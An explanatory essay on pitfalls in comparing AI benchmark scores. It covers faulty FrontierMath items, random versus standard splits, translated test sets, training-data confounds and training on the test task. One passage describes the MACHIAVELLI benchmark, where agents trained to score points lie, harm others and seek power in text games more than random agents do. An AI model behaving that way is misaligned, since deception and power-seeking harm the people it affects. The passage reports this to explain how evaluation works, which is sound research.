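Comparisons between two old scores are more reliable, because the faulty problems affected every model and the order of the models changed little. A narrow lead is less certain, since it may have come entirely from faulty problems. The faults most affected claims about how many problems models can solve. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* estimated a ceiling from the uncorrected test. At that time, models had together solved 57% of the problems at least once, and GPT-5 had solved 46% in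 32 attempts. Some of the problems that looked out of reach were probably faulty. Claude Fable 5, a newer model, scored 87% on the corrected Tiers 1–3.

Some corrections allow the owner to repair old scores. In January 2026 Epoch AI found faults in two Tier 4 problems. For one, the program that checks answers was faulty, so Epoch regraded the saved answers, and five models gained credit. The other problem itself contained a mistake, so the saved answers were no use. Epoch corrected the problem and reran it only on models that had scored above 10% on Tier 4.

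Nobody can do that for a model that its developer has withdrawn. But if the earlier team kept its results for each question, a new team can compare the two systems on the questions that did not change. FrontierMath has 203 of these, more than many benchmarks contain in total.

### The argument over random splits

Researchers avoid all of these problems when they score their systems on the same unaltered questions, but a field that uses one test set for years may come to favour methods that happen to suit that test set. Gorman and Bedrick (2019), in *We need to talk about standard splits*, examined this possibility for part-of-speech taggers, which label each word in a text as a noun, a verb and so on. Since 2002, researchers had trained and tested taggers on the same sections of the Penn Treebank, a collection of *Wall Street Journal* articles.

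Gorman and Bedrick chose nine taggers, published between 2000 and 2018, that had each claimed the best result on this standard split, and got six of them to run. On the standard split they reproduced the published ranking, and every difference was statistically significant. They then randomly divided the data into training and test parts 20 times, retraining and testing all six taggers each time. They did the same with OntoNotes, which contains much of the same text with newly checked labels. For each pair of adjacent taggers in the ranking, the table gives the number of random splits on which the higher-ranked tagger was significantly better.

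| Comparison | Penn Treebank | OntoNotes |
|---|---|---|
| Collins over TnT | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| LAPOS over Collins | 20 of 20 | 7 of 20 |
| Stanford over LAPOS | 1 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| NLP4J over Stanford | 19 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Flair over NLP4J | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

Most of the ranking held up on the random splits, and the exception is less dramatic than the table suggests. Gorman and Bedrick required stronger evidence on the random splits than on the standard one because they were making 20 tests. Stanford scored below LAPOS on only two of the 20 Penn Treebank splits, but it did so on 14 of the OntoNotes splits, which is better evidence that its lead depended on the standard split.

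The size of a lead on the standard split did not show whether it would persist on random splits. In Gorman and Bedrick's own runs, Stanford led LAPOS by 0.13 points and NLP4J led Stanford by 0.07, but only the smaller lead persisted. Gorman and Bedrick recommend also testing any claimed new best result on several random splits.

Random splits matter much more when the dataset is small. *Small data problems in political research* (de Vos and Verberne, 2021) re-examined a study that had trained a program to recognise tweets about a government agency's moral reputation. The original researchers split 200 labelled tweets into 140 for training and 60 for testing. They reported a precision of 0.867, meaning that 86.7% of the tweets the program picked out were really about moral reputation.

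De Vos and Verberne reproduced the published precision of 0.867 exactly, then repeated the experiment with 1,000 different random splits. Precision ranged from 0.3 to 1.0, with a median of 0.69, and only six splits matched or beat the published figure. A later team that used its own random split and copied 0.867 as its baseline would have needed a far better method just to match it. If the original split had instead given an unusually low score, a method that was no better could have appeared to beat it.

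In *We Need to Talk About Random Splits*, Søgaard, Ebert and colleagues (2020) argued that random splits are also misleading, because the test questions come from the same collection as the training examples. They trained systems for seven language tasks and tested them on random splits and on new samples of the kind of text a user would expect them to handle. The new sample was news from a different source for tagging, and later text from the same source for some other tasks.

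The random splits gave better results than the new samples on all seven tasks, as did the standard splits on the five tasks that had one. One task was to detect whether someone had swapped two neighbouring words in a sentence. On random splits, the system avoided 80.8% of the errors that random guessing would make, but on new text it avoided only 45.0%. For tagging, the drop was smaller, from 96.2% to 92.7%.

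Inflated scores can distort a comparison when some systems' scores are inflated more than others. Søgaard and colleagues found such a case. Removing one component from their tagger lowered its result on random splits from 96.2% to 95.2%, but raised it on the new sample from 92.7% to 93.0%, a significant difference. They recommend testing on several independently collected test sets. If that is impossible, they suggest deliberately unfavourable splits, such as training on short sentences and testing on long ones, although even these overestimated performance on most of the tasks.

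The two papers mostly address different questions. Random splits show whether a ranking depends on which examples from one collection were in the test portion, which bears on the method claim. New samples show whether the ranking holds on text from elsewhere, which is closer to the task claim. Søgaard and colleagues' reversal involves one component of one tagger, so it shows that random splits can give the wrong order, but not how often.

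Neither approach works with a baseline score copied from a publication. With a new random split, the team has to retrain the baseline, because some of the new test questions were in the old training set. With a new sample of test questions, the team needs at least a working copy of the baseline. Gorman and Bedrick needed a large computing cluster to retrain just one of their taggers 20 times, and fine-tuning a large language model that often would take far more computing power. For such models, a new sample is usually more practical.

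### Which questions, and who chose them

Readers can allow for a score that comes from a different portion of a test only if they know about it. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, use the term "silent subsetting" for reporting a benchmark result without saying that it comes from only some of the questions, or how the team chose them. They think the usual motive is cost. Agent benchmarks give a model long tasks that require tools, and a full run of a larger one can cost thousands of dollars per model.

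Their audit covers the papers that introduced eight agent benchmarks and four older ones, including GSM8K and MMLU. They scored each paper 0, 0.5 or 1 on up to five kinds of information, including the exact version and portion of the benchmark, the model's settings and the cost. The average was 0.38 for the agent benchmarks and 0.66 for the older ones. For version and portion alone, the agent benchmarks averaged 0.56 and the older ones 1.00. Seven of the eight agent papers scored 0.5 on this item, in several cases because they referred to "the test set" without stating its size precisely.

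These numbers come from one auditor who read each paper once, and a second auditor might have changed several of the scores. The audit also covers only papers that introduce benchmarks, so it does not show how often later papers report a new model's score on a subset without saying so. It does show that a team trying to match an agent benchmark's original conditions will often find them incompletely described in the paper that introduced it, though Moghadasi and Ghaderi found no false statements.

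A disclosed portion of a test can still mislead if researchers chose it for the result it gives. MACHIAVELLI is a benchmark of 134 text-based games that measures how often an agent lies, harms others or seeks power while trying to score points. The MACHIAVELLI paper reports its main comparison on a test set of 30 games. The researchers had picked games in which agents trained to score points behaved badly. On these games, an agent trained to score points behaved less morally than one that acted at random.

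The selection makes that result almost inevitable. If training had made agents behave worse in the 30 games and better in the other 104, the reported averages would look the same. The paper discloses that it selected games and gives the general criterion, but not the exact rule that produced the 30.

To find out whether a new training method makes agents behave better, researchers need games like these, which reward bad behaviour. A team that fine-tunes an agent to behave better can fairly compare it with earlier agents on the same 30 games, but a gain there may not carry over to all 134.

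## Translated test sets

Teams that fine-tune a model for a language other than English often have little to test it on except translated English benchmarks. The team in the invented example was in this position, and compared its model's score on translated questions with a baseline's score on English ones. The term L in the sum for D is the effect of such a mismatch.

### Two ways to use a translation

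A team that evaluates its model on a translated test set can compare the score with a baseline's published score on the original, or it can run the baseline on the translation too.

Let s_A be the new model's score on the original questions, and t_A the change in that score when the model gets the translated questions instead. Let s_B and t_B be the same quantities for the baseline. The first comparison gives

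(s_A + t_A) − s_B = (s_A − s_B) + t_A,

and the second gives

(s_A + t_A) − (s_B + t_B) = (s_A − s_B) + (t_A − t_B).

The first result includes the whole effect of translation on the new model. Part of that effect comes from the model's command of the second language, which the team may want to measure, and the rest comes from the quality of the translation. A single score cannot separate the two. In the second comparison, the effects cancel only if translation changes both scores by the same amount.

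Suppose model A gets 80% of a four-option test right in English and model B gets 75%. Translators then spoil a random fifth of the questions so badly that models can only guess, and guesses are right 25% of the time. On the translation, A scores

0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 25% = 69.0%,

and B scores 65.0%. A still leads on the shared translation, by 4 points instead of 5. Compared with B's published 75.0%, however, A seems to be 6 points worse. If the translation had instead given away the answers to a fifth of the questions, A would have scored 84.0% and B 80.0%. The lead on the shared translation would again be 4 points, but A would seem to beat B's published score by 9.

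When both models are tested on the same translation, faults that affect them equally therefore shrink the lead but don't reverse it. Chance aside, the order changes only if the translation hurts or helps one model more than the other.

### What changes in translation

The most obvious fault is a mistranslated term. In *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, Ingimundarson, Friðriksdóttir and colleagues (2026) examined tests of Icelandic and found a multiple-choice question whose correct answer, the country Turkey, had been translated as *kalkúnn*, the bird. In another test, the translator had replaced English names with Icelandic ones, turning Louis Pasteur into "Louis Guðmundsson" in a question about the process he invented for milk. In *Recovered in Translation*, Yukhymenko, Alexandrov and Vechev (2026) give examples from Ukrainian versions of MMLU. "Aquatic organism" became a phrase meaning "watery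 organism", and the answer "Only I", with "I" as a Roman numeral, became "Only me".

A model may guess what the translator meant in such cases, but some questions are too garbled to understand. One item in an Icelandic version of ARC, a set of US school science questions, consists of the word for "gases" 399 times in a row. The project that uses this version has a filter for repetitive items, so models may never be tested on that one.

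Translation can also make a question easier. Each item in Winogrande, a test of common sense, is a sentence with a gap and two nouns that could fill it. In one item, some people worried the wine would ruin the bed and the blanket, but the ____ was not ruined. English grammar allows either noun. In Ukrainian, a past-tense verb agrees with its subject in gender, and "bed" is neuter while "blanket" is feminine. An existing translation used the neuter verb, so a model could pick "bed" from the grammar alone. Yukhymenko and colleagues fixed the question by printing all the possible verb endings side by side.

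Other questions can be translated accurately but make little sense as a test for speakers of the new language. One ARC question is about the causes of low rainfall in Nevada, and it is still about Nevada in Icelandic. For *Global MMLU* (Singh, Romanou and colleagues, 2024), annotators reviewed 2,850 MMLU questions, 50 from each subject, and judged that 28% required knowledge of a particular culture, region or English dialect. Of the questions that depended on geography, 84.9% concerned North America or Europe. A model that does well on a translated MMLU may therefore be good at questions about the United States and poor at questions about the country whose language it is using. This weakens the task claim, that the model is better at what the test is meant to measure, even when the score claim is true.

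Translated text tends to be simpler and more explicit than original writing, and it keeps traces of the source language. Linguists call this style translationese. Its effect can be hard to see in any single sentence. Suppose a model has to decide whether "The children are outside" follows from "The children are playing in the park". A translator who works on the two sentences separately might render "children" as *niños* in one and *chicos* in the other. Both are good Spanish, but the sentences now share fewer words, and a model that relies on shared words may do worse.

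### How faulty the translations are

To check whether their examples were typical, Ingimundarson and colleagues labelled random samples from 12 benchmarks. Three of them, all with a background in Icelandic linguistics and language technology, marked each question as valid, flawed, or severely flawed. The last label also covered clearly poor machine translation.

A machine-translated version of HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most sensible ending to a short description, had the worst result. None of the three found a valid question among 250. In a machine-translated MMLU, fewer than 10% of the sampled questions were valid, although the sample had only 28 questions. A version of Winogrande that people had translated and adapted for Iceland had no severely flawed questions in its sample.

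Knowing which translator a benchmark's makers used is not enough to judge its quality. Claude 3.5 Sonnet translated two Icelandic versions of ARC. Annotators judged 20% of the questions valid and 37% severely flawed in one version, compared with 55% and 7% in the other. Claims that a test was translated by humans are not always reliable either. The error that replaced Turkey with the bird comes from Belebele, a reading test. Its makers said they had used no machine translation, but Ingimundarson and colleagues suspect that some of the translators did.

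The exact percentages are uncertain because the annotators often knew which tests were machine translations, and they agreed poorly with one another about HellaSwag, MMLU and the worse version of ARC. The audit also did not run any models, so it does not show how much the faults changed scores or rankings.

Yukhymenko and colleagues used language models to retranslate four benchmarks, translating each question together with its answer options. For most of the benchmarks, they generated several candidate translations and then chose or combined the best. They then measured the scores of four mid-sized models on the old and new versions, averaging across up to eight languages.

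| Benchmark | Average change in score on the new translation |
|---|---|
| Winogrande | +3.4 points |
| ARC-Challenge | +2.4 points |
| HellaSwag | +1.6 points |
| MMLU | +0.9 points |

Yukhymenko and colleagues take the higher scores as further evidence of better translations. This is mostly plausible, since a model can answer more questions when they make sense. But a test that gives away its answers also produces high scores, so higher scores alone don't show which version is better. In Bulgarian, all four models scored higher on an older Winogrande translation that professional translators had worked on than on the new automated one.

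Llama 3.1 8B scored 52.1% on the old Romanian translation of Winogrande and 61.6% on the new one. If one paper used the old translation and another used the new one, the second could claim a gain of 9.5 points on "Romanian Winogrande" with exactly the same model. Whichever translation is better, a team that copies a published score for comparison has to test its own model on the same translation.

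### When rankings survive

The evidence is more reassuring if both models take the same translated test. For *MultiLoKo*, Hupkes and Bogoychev (2025) collected 500 questions in each of 31 languages, on topics that matter to speakers of that language. They had people translate the English questions into the other 30 languages, and the questions in those languages into English, then made a second set of translations with Google Translate. They compared 11 models on the human and machine translations of the same questions.

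Every model's average score was lower on the machine translations, by 2% to 34% of its score on the human translations. But the two rankings had a correlation of 0.97 (1 means an identical order). Three pairs of neighbouring models swapped places, and the models in each pair were already statistically indistinguishable. Hupkes and Bogoychev conclude that machine translation can be acceptable for comparing models, because it lowers all their scores. Replacing the locally written questions with ones translated from English did not change the ranking.

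The correlation is less comforting for a team that claims a narrow win. The usual formula for a rank correlation is

1 − 6 × Σd² / [n(n² − 1)],

where n is the number of models and d is how many places each one moved. Three swaps between neighbours move six models by one place each, so Σd² is 6, and with 11 models the result is 1 − 36/1,320, or 0.97. A correlation this high is thus compatible with reversing three of the ten comparisons between neighbours. A paper that claims to surpass the best earlier system is usually making a comparison of that kind.

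The loss from machine translation also varied by model. It averaged 5.8 points for Llama 3.1 405B and 2.8 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so switching from human to machine translations shifted the comparison by 3 points in Claude's favor. The effect in a single language could be much larger. Most models lost 20 points or more in at least one language, and some gained up to 10 in another. Rankings averaged over 30 languages hide these differences, but they matter to a team that fine-tunes a model for one language, because its result depends on a single translation.

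In scores from Yukhymenko and colleagues, two models changed order when Winogrande was retranslated into Romanian. Qwen3 8B led Llama 3.1 8B by 56.6% to 52.1% on the old translation, but Llama led by 61.6% to 58.8% on the new one. In Ukrainian, the top two models kept their order, but Gemma 3 12B's lead over Qwen3 8B shrank from 7.3 points to 1.1. The test has 1,267 questions, so chance probably contributed to both changes, but the new translations clearly did not shift every model's score equally.

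Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *Gold vs. Translation*, tested whether models rank in the same order on a translated test as on questions written in the target language. They compared translations of MMLU with seven sets of native questions in Swedish, Danish, Norwegian, Estonian and Lithuanian. They ran 29 models on each pair of tests and measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if both tests put the models in the same order and 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

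Agreement was highest, at 0.89, for Swedish university entrance and professional licensing exams, and lowest, at 0.51, for questions about Swedish people and events. If there were no ties, about 94% of pairs of models came in the same order on the exams and about 75% on the questions about people and events. Sweden-specific facts are one likely reason for the lower figure. But that test also required written answers, while all the others were multiple choice, so the study cannot separate the two explanations.

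High agreement can also arise because strong models do well on almost everything. The 29 models ranged from fewer than 2 billion parameters to more than 70 billion, and most of the large ones would outscore the small ones on nearly any test. Thellmann and colleagues therefore predicted each model's native score from its size and its reading score in the language, then checked whether adding the translated MMLU score improved the prediction. It did so robustly for four of the seven native tests, with weaker evidence for two and no significant improvement for the Swedish facts.

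The Danish citizenship test shows why it was worth controlling for model size and reading score. Its rank correlation with the translated MMLU was 0.82, but after those controls the translated MMLU score explained less than 1% more of the variation between models. One weakness of this check is that the reading score came from Belebele, which is also a translated test. All the MMLU translations came from DeepL, and other translators might give different results.

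Questions about particular cultures may also affect how models rank. When Singh and colleagues ranked 14 models only on the questions that annotators had called culturally sensitive, the ranking differed from that on the whole sample by an average of 5.7 rank changes, compared with 3.4 for the remaining questions. Some of that gap is expected, because the remaining questions make up 72% of the sample and so largely determine its ranking. The subjects also differ. Humanities questions make up more than half of the sensitive group but only about a tenth of the other, so models that are good at history or philosophy would rank higher on the sensitive questions regardless of how well they understand Western culture.

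### A translation that favoured the fine-tuned models

A translated test set may favour a model that has learned from text by the same translator, though in most of these examples there was no particular reason to expect translation to favour either model. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (Kirouane and Petrocheilos, 2026) describes what seems to be a case of such favouring at Sophea AI, a company in Athens.

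They fine-tuned several open models to reason in Greek. The base models could answer Greek questions but did not write out their reasoning in Greek. The training data included 59,107 questions with worked reasoning. To make most of these, they translated questions from public English datasets, had a commercial language model solve each one in Greek, and kept only the solutions with a correct final answer.

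Kirouane and Petrocheilos used GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems, for the maths part of their test. Another Greek research group had already produced human translations of 250 questions. Kirouane and Petrocheilos enlarged the test with 1,095 other GSM8K questions that they had translated by machine, and kept the two groups of questions separate as a check. The table below gives the scores of the base model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and three fine-tuned versions of it. The last column pools the two groups, weighting each by its number of questions.

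| Model | 250 human-translated questions | 1,095 machine-translated questions | All 1,345 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 95.6% | 90.7% | 91.6% |
| Fine-tuned on 15,607 reasoning examples | 94.0% | 95.1% | 94.9% |
| Fine-tuned on all the reasoning examples | 93.6% | 95.3% | 95.0% |
| Fine-tuned on reasoning, then also on general examples | 87.6% | 90.4% | 89.9% |

The base model leads all three fine-tuned versions on the human translations but trails two of them by more than 4 points on the machine translations. The machine-translated questions make up 81% of the total, so they largely determine the pooled result. A paper that reported only the last column would claim that fine-tuning on 15,607 examples had raised the maths score by 3.3 points, even though the score fell by 1.6 points on the human-translated questions.

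This is the safer of the two kinds of comparison because both models were tested on the same questions in the same language. Even so, the machine-translated questions gave the opposite result from the human-translated ones, because switching to machine translation lowered the base model's score by 4.9 points and raised every fine-tuned version's score by 1.1 to 2.8 points.

Kirouane and Petrocheilos attribute this to the translations, which came from the same model that wrote the mathematical reasoning in the training data. Fine-tuning would have made the new models familiar with that model's vocabulary and phrasing, which the base model had not been trained on. Searching the training data for test questions would not reveal this advantage, because the training data shares the test's style but not its questions.

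### How far the explanation holds

The explanation fits the table, but the experiment does not isolate the effect of the translator, because the two groups contain different questions. If the machine-translated questions had been harder in general, the fine-tuned models should have done worse on them too, but they did better. The questions could still have been harder for the base model in particular, for a reason unrelated to the translation.

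Another result from the same study suggests that this is part of the answer. Kirouane and Petrocheilos also ran models on the English originals of the machine-translated questions. The base model scored 94.0% on them, and a fine-tuned model from the same project scored 96.2%. That fine-tuned model may not be one of the three in the table, but it led by 2.2 points on these questions with no Greek involved. If the same holds for the models in the table, about half of their lead on the machine-translated questions does not come from the translator's style.

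The human-translated group is also small, at 250 questions. The base model leads by 95.6% to 94.0%, a difference of four questions with a standard error of about 2 points, so the fine-tuned model could actually be slightly better on human translations as well. The evidence that the two groups differ is stronger, since the gap between these two models changes by 6.0 points, with a standard error of about 2.3. The results from the three fine-tuned models are not independent, though, because the models share training data and are all compared with the same base-model scores. Flaws in how the study scored Greek numbers, and the variation it found between repeated training runs, add some further uncertainty.

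A direct test would have a human, the model that wrote the training data, and an unrelated model each translate the same questions. If Kirouane and Petrocheilos are right, the fine-tuned models should have an extra advantage only on the translation by the model that wrote their training data. If they have it on both machine translations, the cause is machine-translated Greek in general. If they have it on all three, the fine-tuned models are better at these problems. The study used only one translation model and did not machine-translate the 250 questions that already had a human version, which would have been the easiest improvement.

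### An earlier demonstration

An older experiment gives firmer support to the idea that training on translated text can raise scores on translated tests. In *Translation Artifacts in Cross-lingual Transfer Learning*, Artetxe, Labaka and Agirre (2020) studied a task in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. The main benchmark for this task in languages other than English was XNLI. Its creators wrote the sentence pairs in English, then hired professionals to translate each sentence separately.

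Artetxe and colleagues fine-tuned models on an English training set and, separately, on a copy they had machine-translated into Finnish and back. The copy contained the same examples, slightly reworded and with traces of translation. This change in training data alone raised the average score of one model, RoBERTa, from 77.7% to 82.3% on XNLI questions machine-translated into English.

Other researchers had seen similar gains and attributed them to more varied training data. If they were right, the gains should also appear on untranslated text. No existing test had been written in a language other than English, so Artetxe and colleagues had native speakers write 2,490 sentence pairs in Spanish and had the pairs translated into English both professionally and by machine. The scores below are for XLM-R, a multilingual model.

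| Test | Original training text | Training text translated to Finnish and back |
|---|---|---|
| XNLI, original English | 90.5% | 89.7% |
| XNLI, human translation into Spanish | 85.5% | 86.5% |
| New test, original Spanish | 81.0% | 80.8% |
| New test, human translation into English | 77.5% | 78.8% |
| New test, machine translation into English | 78.5% | 79.2% |

Models trained on the retranslated text scored higher on all three translated tests and slightly lower on both original tests. Each score is an average over five training runs, and the pattern was similar for other versions of the training data. The new test contained the same sentence pairs in all its forms, so differences between questions cannot explain the pattern there, though they might explain the results of the Greek study.

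Artetxe and colleagues traced the effect to shared words. In original English, a sentence that follows from another often repeats its words, and models learn to use this as a shortcut. Translating the two sentences separately removes some of the repetition, so the shortcut fails on translated tests. Models trained on retranslated text rely on it less. On a set of questions designed to mislead models that count shared words, training on retranslated text raised RoBERTa's score from 64.9% to 80.6%. But the model did not get better at the task in general. Its score on questions about opposites fell from 72.9% to 56.6%, and it also got worse at reasoning about numbers.

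By using translated training text, Artetxe and colleagues improved on the best earlier XNLI results by 4.3 points for one way of handling other languages and 2.8 for another. They did beat the published scores, and they said openly where the gain came from. A team that had found the same method but hadn't run the Spanish test could easily have reported that its model understood other languages better.

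The experiment also complicates the Greek account, because the models gained on professional human translations as well as machine ones. Training on translated text can therefore help even when the training and test sets have different translators. The effect probably depends on the task. Translating two sentences separately changes how many words they share, but an arithmetic problem has no second sentence to compare.

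Machine-written reference answers can also affect a comparison. BLEU, for example, scores a translation system by how much its output overlaps with reference translations, which people normally write. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Wikipedia in the Era of LLMs*, replaced the references in Flores, a benchmark of sentences from Wikipedia, with translations by GPT-4o-mini. Most scores rose, but by different amounts. For French, Facebook's NLLB trailed a system from Helsinki-NLP by 87.04 to 88.39 with the human references, but led by 96.75 to 89.40 with the machine-written ones.

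The reversal came entirely from the references, since neither translation system had changed. NLLB's French was presumably closer in wording to GPT-4o-mini's, which does not mean it was better French. Huang and colleagues replaced every reference to simulate a possible future, and estimate that language models have so far affected only about 1% of the text in some categories of Wikipedia articles. But a team that has a language model write the reference answers for its own test would create the full effect immediately, and would favour its own system if it had trained that system on the same model's output.

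### Checking a translated test

Kirouane and Petrocheilos recommend keeping a human-translated subset in any machine-translated benchmark. They found their problem only because they had one and looked at it separately. The check would be stronger with two changes. The subset should be a random sample of the machine-translated questions, and both models should answer each sampled question in both versions. A team can then calculate

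(A's lead on the machine version) − (A's lead on the human version),

which estimates how far the machine translation favours A. Because the questions are the same, their difficulty cancels out, and less of the result is due to chance. The human translators have to work without machine translation, or the two versions may share the same style. It would also help to use a translator from a different model family than the one that produced the training data, and to give the scores on the two versions in separate columns.

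When the baseline is only a published score on the English original, the team cannot run it on the translation, but it can still run its own model on the English questions. In the invented example, this would remove L completely, and using all 2,000 questions would remove Q as well. However, the result would show whether the new model is better in English, which may not be the purpose of the fine-tuning. One of the Greek fine-tuned models, based on OpenAI's Gpt-OSS-20B, scored 91.9% on the English maths questions, compared with 95.5% for its base model. A team that cannot run the baseline has no direct evidence that its own model is better in Greek, however good its translation is.

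Human translation also leaves two of the problems in place, the questions about Nevada and the translated style that helped the models in the 2020 experiment. Only questions written in the target language avoid both, and good ones are hard to write. Kirouane and Petrocheilos wrote a set of commonsense questions directly in Greek, but every model they tested scored 96% or 97%, so the set could not show which model was better.

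## Training data the earlier system did not have

Two systems can answer the same questions, worded the same way, even though their developers had different training data available. This difference is the source of the term T in the sum for D. It can undermine a claim that a method is better, but not a claim that a system is better.

In *HuatuoGPT-3*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) make both kinds of claim about medical models they fine-tuned. Their 27-billion-parameter model scored 71.4 on HealthBench Professional, higher than OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. This is a claim about a system, so it holds regardless of what data OpenAI used.

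They also claim that their training method, OnePO, is better than the alternatives. With 20,000 training examples, OnePO scored 67.2 on HealthBench, which grades answers to health questions against criteria written by doctors. This was 2.7 points above the usual two-stage method, in which a model first imitates example answers and then goes through reinforcement learning, where it tries out answers and is rewarded for good ones. It was 7.4 points above reinforcement learning alone.

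OnePO's 2.7-point lead over the two-stage method is better evidence for OnePO than its 7.4-point lead over reinforcement learning alone. OnePO and the two-stage method both learn from "teacher" answers, which come from a stronger model or another curated source. Reinforcement learning alone doesn't use these answers, so the 7.4-point lead also includes the benefit of having them.

### When extra data is fair

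Suppose a team trains a model with a new method on 50,000 examples, while the published baseline was trained on 10,000. The new system may well be better, and the team can say so. But the team cannot yet credit the gain to its method, because the extra 40,000 examples could also explain it.

If the team instead uses an old method on a dataset it has just built, it wants to measure the effect of the new data. Everything else about the training then has to match, including how long the model trains. A larger dataset may produce a higher score only because it is larger. That advantage is fair if the team claims to have collected more data, but not if it claims the data is better.

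Many papers compare a model fine-tuned for a task with a general model that has seen no examples of the task. Such examples help a great deal, as the comparison of Jev with published classifiers showed. Someone who needs the task done can still choose the fine-tuned model based on its higher score. But that score does not show that its base model or fine-tuning recipe is better, since the general model might score higher after training on the same examples.

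### Four scores instead of two

A team can separate the effect of a method from the effect of its data by training each method on each dataset.

| | Old data | New data |
|---|---|---|
| Old method | 70% | 76% |
| New method | 72% | 80% |

The new method adds 2 points on the old data and 4 on the new. The new data adds 6 points with the old method and 8 with the new. The interaction is the amount by which the two changes together exceed the sum of their separate effects:

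80 − 76 − 72 + 70 = 2 points.

The total gain of 10 points is therefore 2 from the method, 6 from the data and 2 from their combination.

A typical paper reports only the 70% and the 80%, and often copies the 70% from an earlier publication. The values in the other two cells could vary widely without changing those two scores.

| Old method, new data | New method, old data | Source of the 10-point gain |
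|---|---|---|
| 80% | 70% | The data alone |
| 70% | 80% | The method alone |
| 70% | 70% | The combination; neither helps by itself |
| 84% | 66% | The data; the new method costs 4 points |

In the last row, the team would have done better to keep the old method, although its table shows a new record.

One more training run can be enough to support a claim that the new method is better. If the team trains the old method on the new data and gets 76%, the new method is 4 points better on that data, though it might not help someone who has only the old data. If the team can't run the old method but the old data is public, it can train the new method on the old data and compare the result with the published score.

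The interaction is the hardest of these quantities to measure because it depends on all four scores. If each score has an independent standard error of 1 point, the standard error is about 1.4 points for the difference between two scores and 2 points for the interaction. The interaction in the invented table could easily be due to chance.

A small experiment by Chen and colleagues shows an interaction much too large for that. They made up a drug, AHA-Medicine, and mentioned it only in the teacher's answers, which called it the most powerful medicine of 2026. A model earned a reward of 0.5 for learning this claim and 1.0 for recognising that the drug was fictitious. Reinforcement learning alone failed because the model never saw the name. An existing method that adds the teacher's answers to reinforcement learning also stayed near zero. OnePO, which had the same answers, reached 1.0.

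The fourth cell would be OnePO without the teacher's answers. OnePO changes only how a model learns from those answers, so without them it is ordinary reinforcement learning and would have failed too. Neither the data nor the method achieved anything alone in this experiment, so the whole gain comes from their interaction. But Chen and colleagues designed the task to expose a weakness in the existing method. The result also depends on which old method is the baseline, because the two-stage method reached 0.5 with the teacher's answers.

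### Shared reference models

Filling in each cell takes a full training run when the data is the general text a model first learns from. Nezhurina and colleagues, whose scores for C4 and FineWeb-Edu appeared earlier, published baseline runs that other teams can reuse. They trained models of four sizes, from 0.13 to 1.7 billion parameters, on each of nine datasets, with the same architecture and training procedure. They released the models, intermediate versions, training logs and code. A team with a new dataset can follow the same procedure once and compare its model with nine others that differ only in their data.

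The amount of training also affected scores in these runs. The 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of the Nemotron-CC-HQ dataset averaged 67% over 11 benchmarks, while the one trained on 300 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu averaged 57%. A model trained on a trillion tokens of FineWeb-Edu averaged 60%, so about 3 of the 10 points came from longer training rather than better text.

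Even a matched comparison may hold only at the model size tested. MixtureVitae ranked eighth of nine datasets with the smallest models and fourth with the largest, so a team that compared datasets on small models to save money would have rejected it. Nezhurina and colleagues tuned the procedure on C4 and FineWeb-Edu, so it may suit some datasets better than others.

At the largest size, the model trained on MixtureVitae came within about a point of the one trained on FineWeb-Edu on average, almost entirely because of two multiple-choice tests. It scored 39% to the FineWeb-Edu model's 26% on MMLU and 49% to 21% on CommonsenseQA. The FineWeb-Edu model's scores on both tests are close to guessing. On the other nine tests, the FineWeb-Edu model led by 64% to 59%. MixtureVitae includes a lot of instructions and worked reasoning, so training on it may have improved the model's ability to take such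 tests more than the knowledge they are meant to measure.

### Practice on the task

*Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) examines how much of the apparent progress in language models comes from "training on the test task", which means any use of knowledge about a benchmark's task during training. A developer may add questions and answers to the general training text, rewrite other text in question form, or choose the mix of text that gives the best benchmark scores.

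Unlike contamination, none of this requires the model to see any test questions. The researchers do not consider the practice cheating and doubt that anyone could prevent it. They compare it to altitude training for the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City. The organisers did not ban altitude training, and athletes came to regard it as a good way to train.

They tested 56 models, with 70 million to 70 billion parameters, on MMLU and GSM8K. None of the developers' reports mentioned fine-tuning. The researchers divided the models into those trained before and after November 2023, roughly when such reports began to describe task-related training data. To allow for differences in computing power, they fitted the equation

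A = α max(0, log C − c) + θN + r,

where A is a model's accuracy, C is the computing power its general training used, and r is the score from guessing. The constant c marks the point at which models start to beat guessing, and α is how fast they improve after that. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' average lead at equal computing power. It was 7.3 points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K.

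Next they fine-tuned every model on the same task data and tested it again. For MMLU they used about 100,000 questions from the training sets of other multiple-choice benchmarks, and for GSM8K about 600,000 maths problems. The older models often improved from guessing to much higher scores, while the newer ones gained little. On both benchmarks, the newer models' remaining lead was about half a point, which was not significant.

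Several checks support this interpretation. The researchers fine-tuned copies of the older models on the task data, and the copies scored 8.6 points higher than the originals on MMLU and 22.3 points higher on GSM8K. When they then fine-tuned both groups on the same data, the gap shrank to less than a point. This adjustment can therefore remove an advantage known to come from training on task data. In another check, they gave the newer models the most favourable learning rate (how strongly each example changes the model), but those models still had no significant lead.

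To test whether contamination could explain the lead instead, the researchers changed the format of the questions. Models usually take ARC and HellaSwag without seeing a list of options, and are scored on which answer they give the highest probability as a continuation of the text. The newer models had no significant lead in that format, but when the questions were presented as multiple choice, they led by 12.0 points on ARC and 11.4 on HellaSwag. Removing the options from MMLU reduced their lead from 6.8 points to 0.8, which was not significant. If the newer models had memorised the MMLU answers, they should have kept more of their lead. This is good evidence against contamination as the main cause on MMLU, but the researchers had no equivalent test for GSM8K, which is not multiple choice.

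On five further benchmarks the results were less uniform.

| Benchmark | Newer models' lead before fine-tuning | Lead after the same fine-tuning | Still significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 1.4 points | About 0 | No |
| MuSR | 1.5 points | About 0 | No |
| BBH | 2.5 points | 1.5 points | No |
| MMLU Pro | 3.6 points | 2.4 points | Yes |
| MATH Level 5 | 1.6 points | 1.3 points | Yes |

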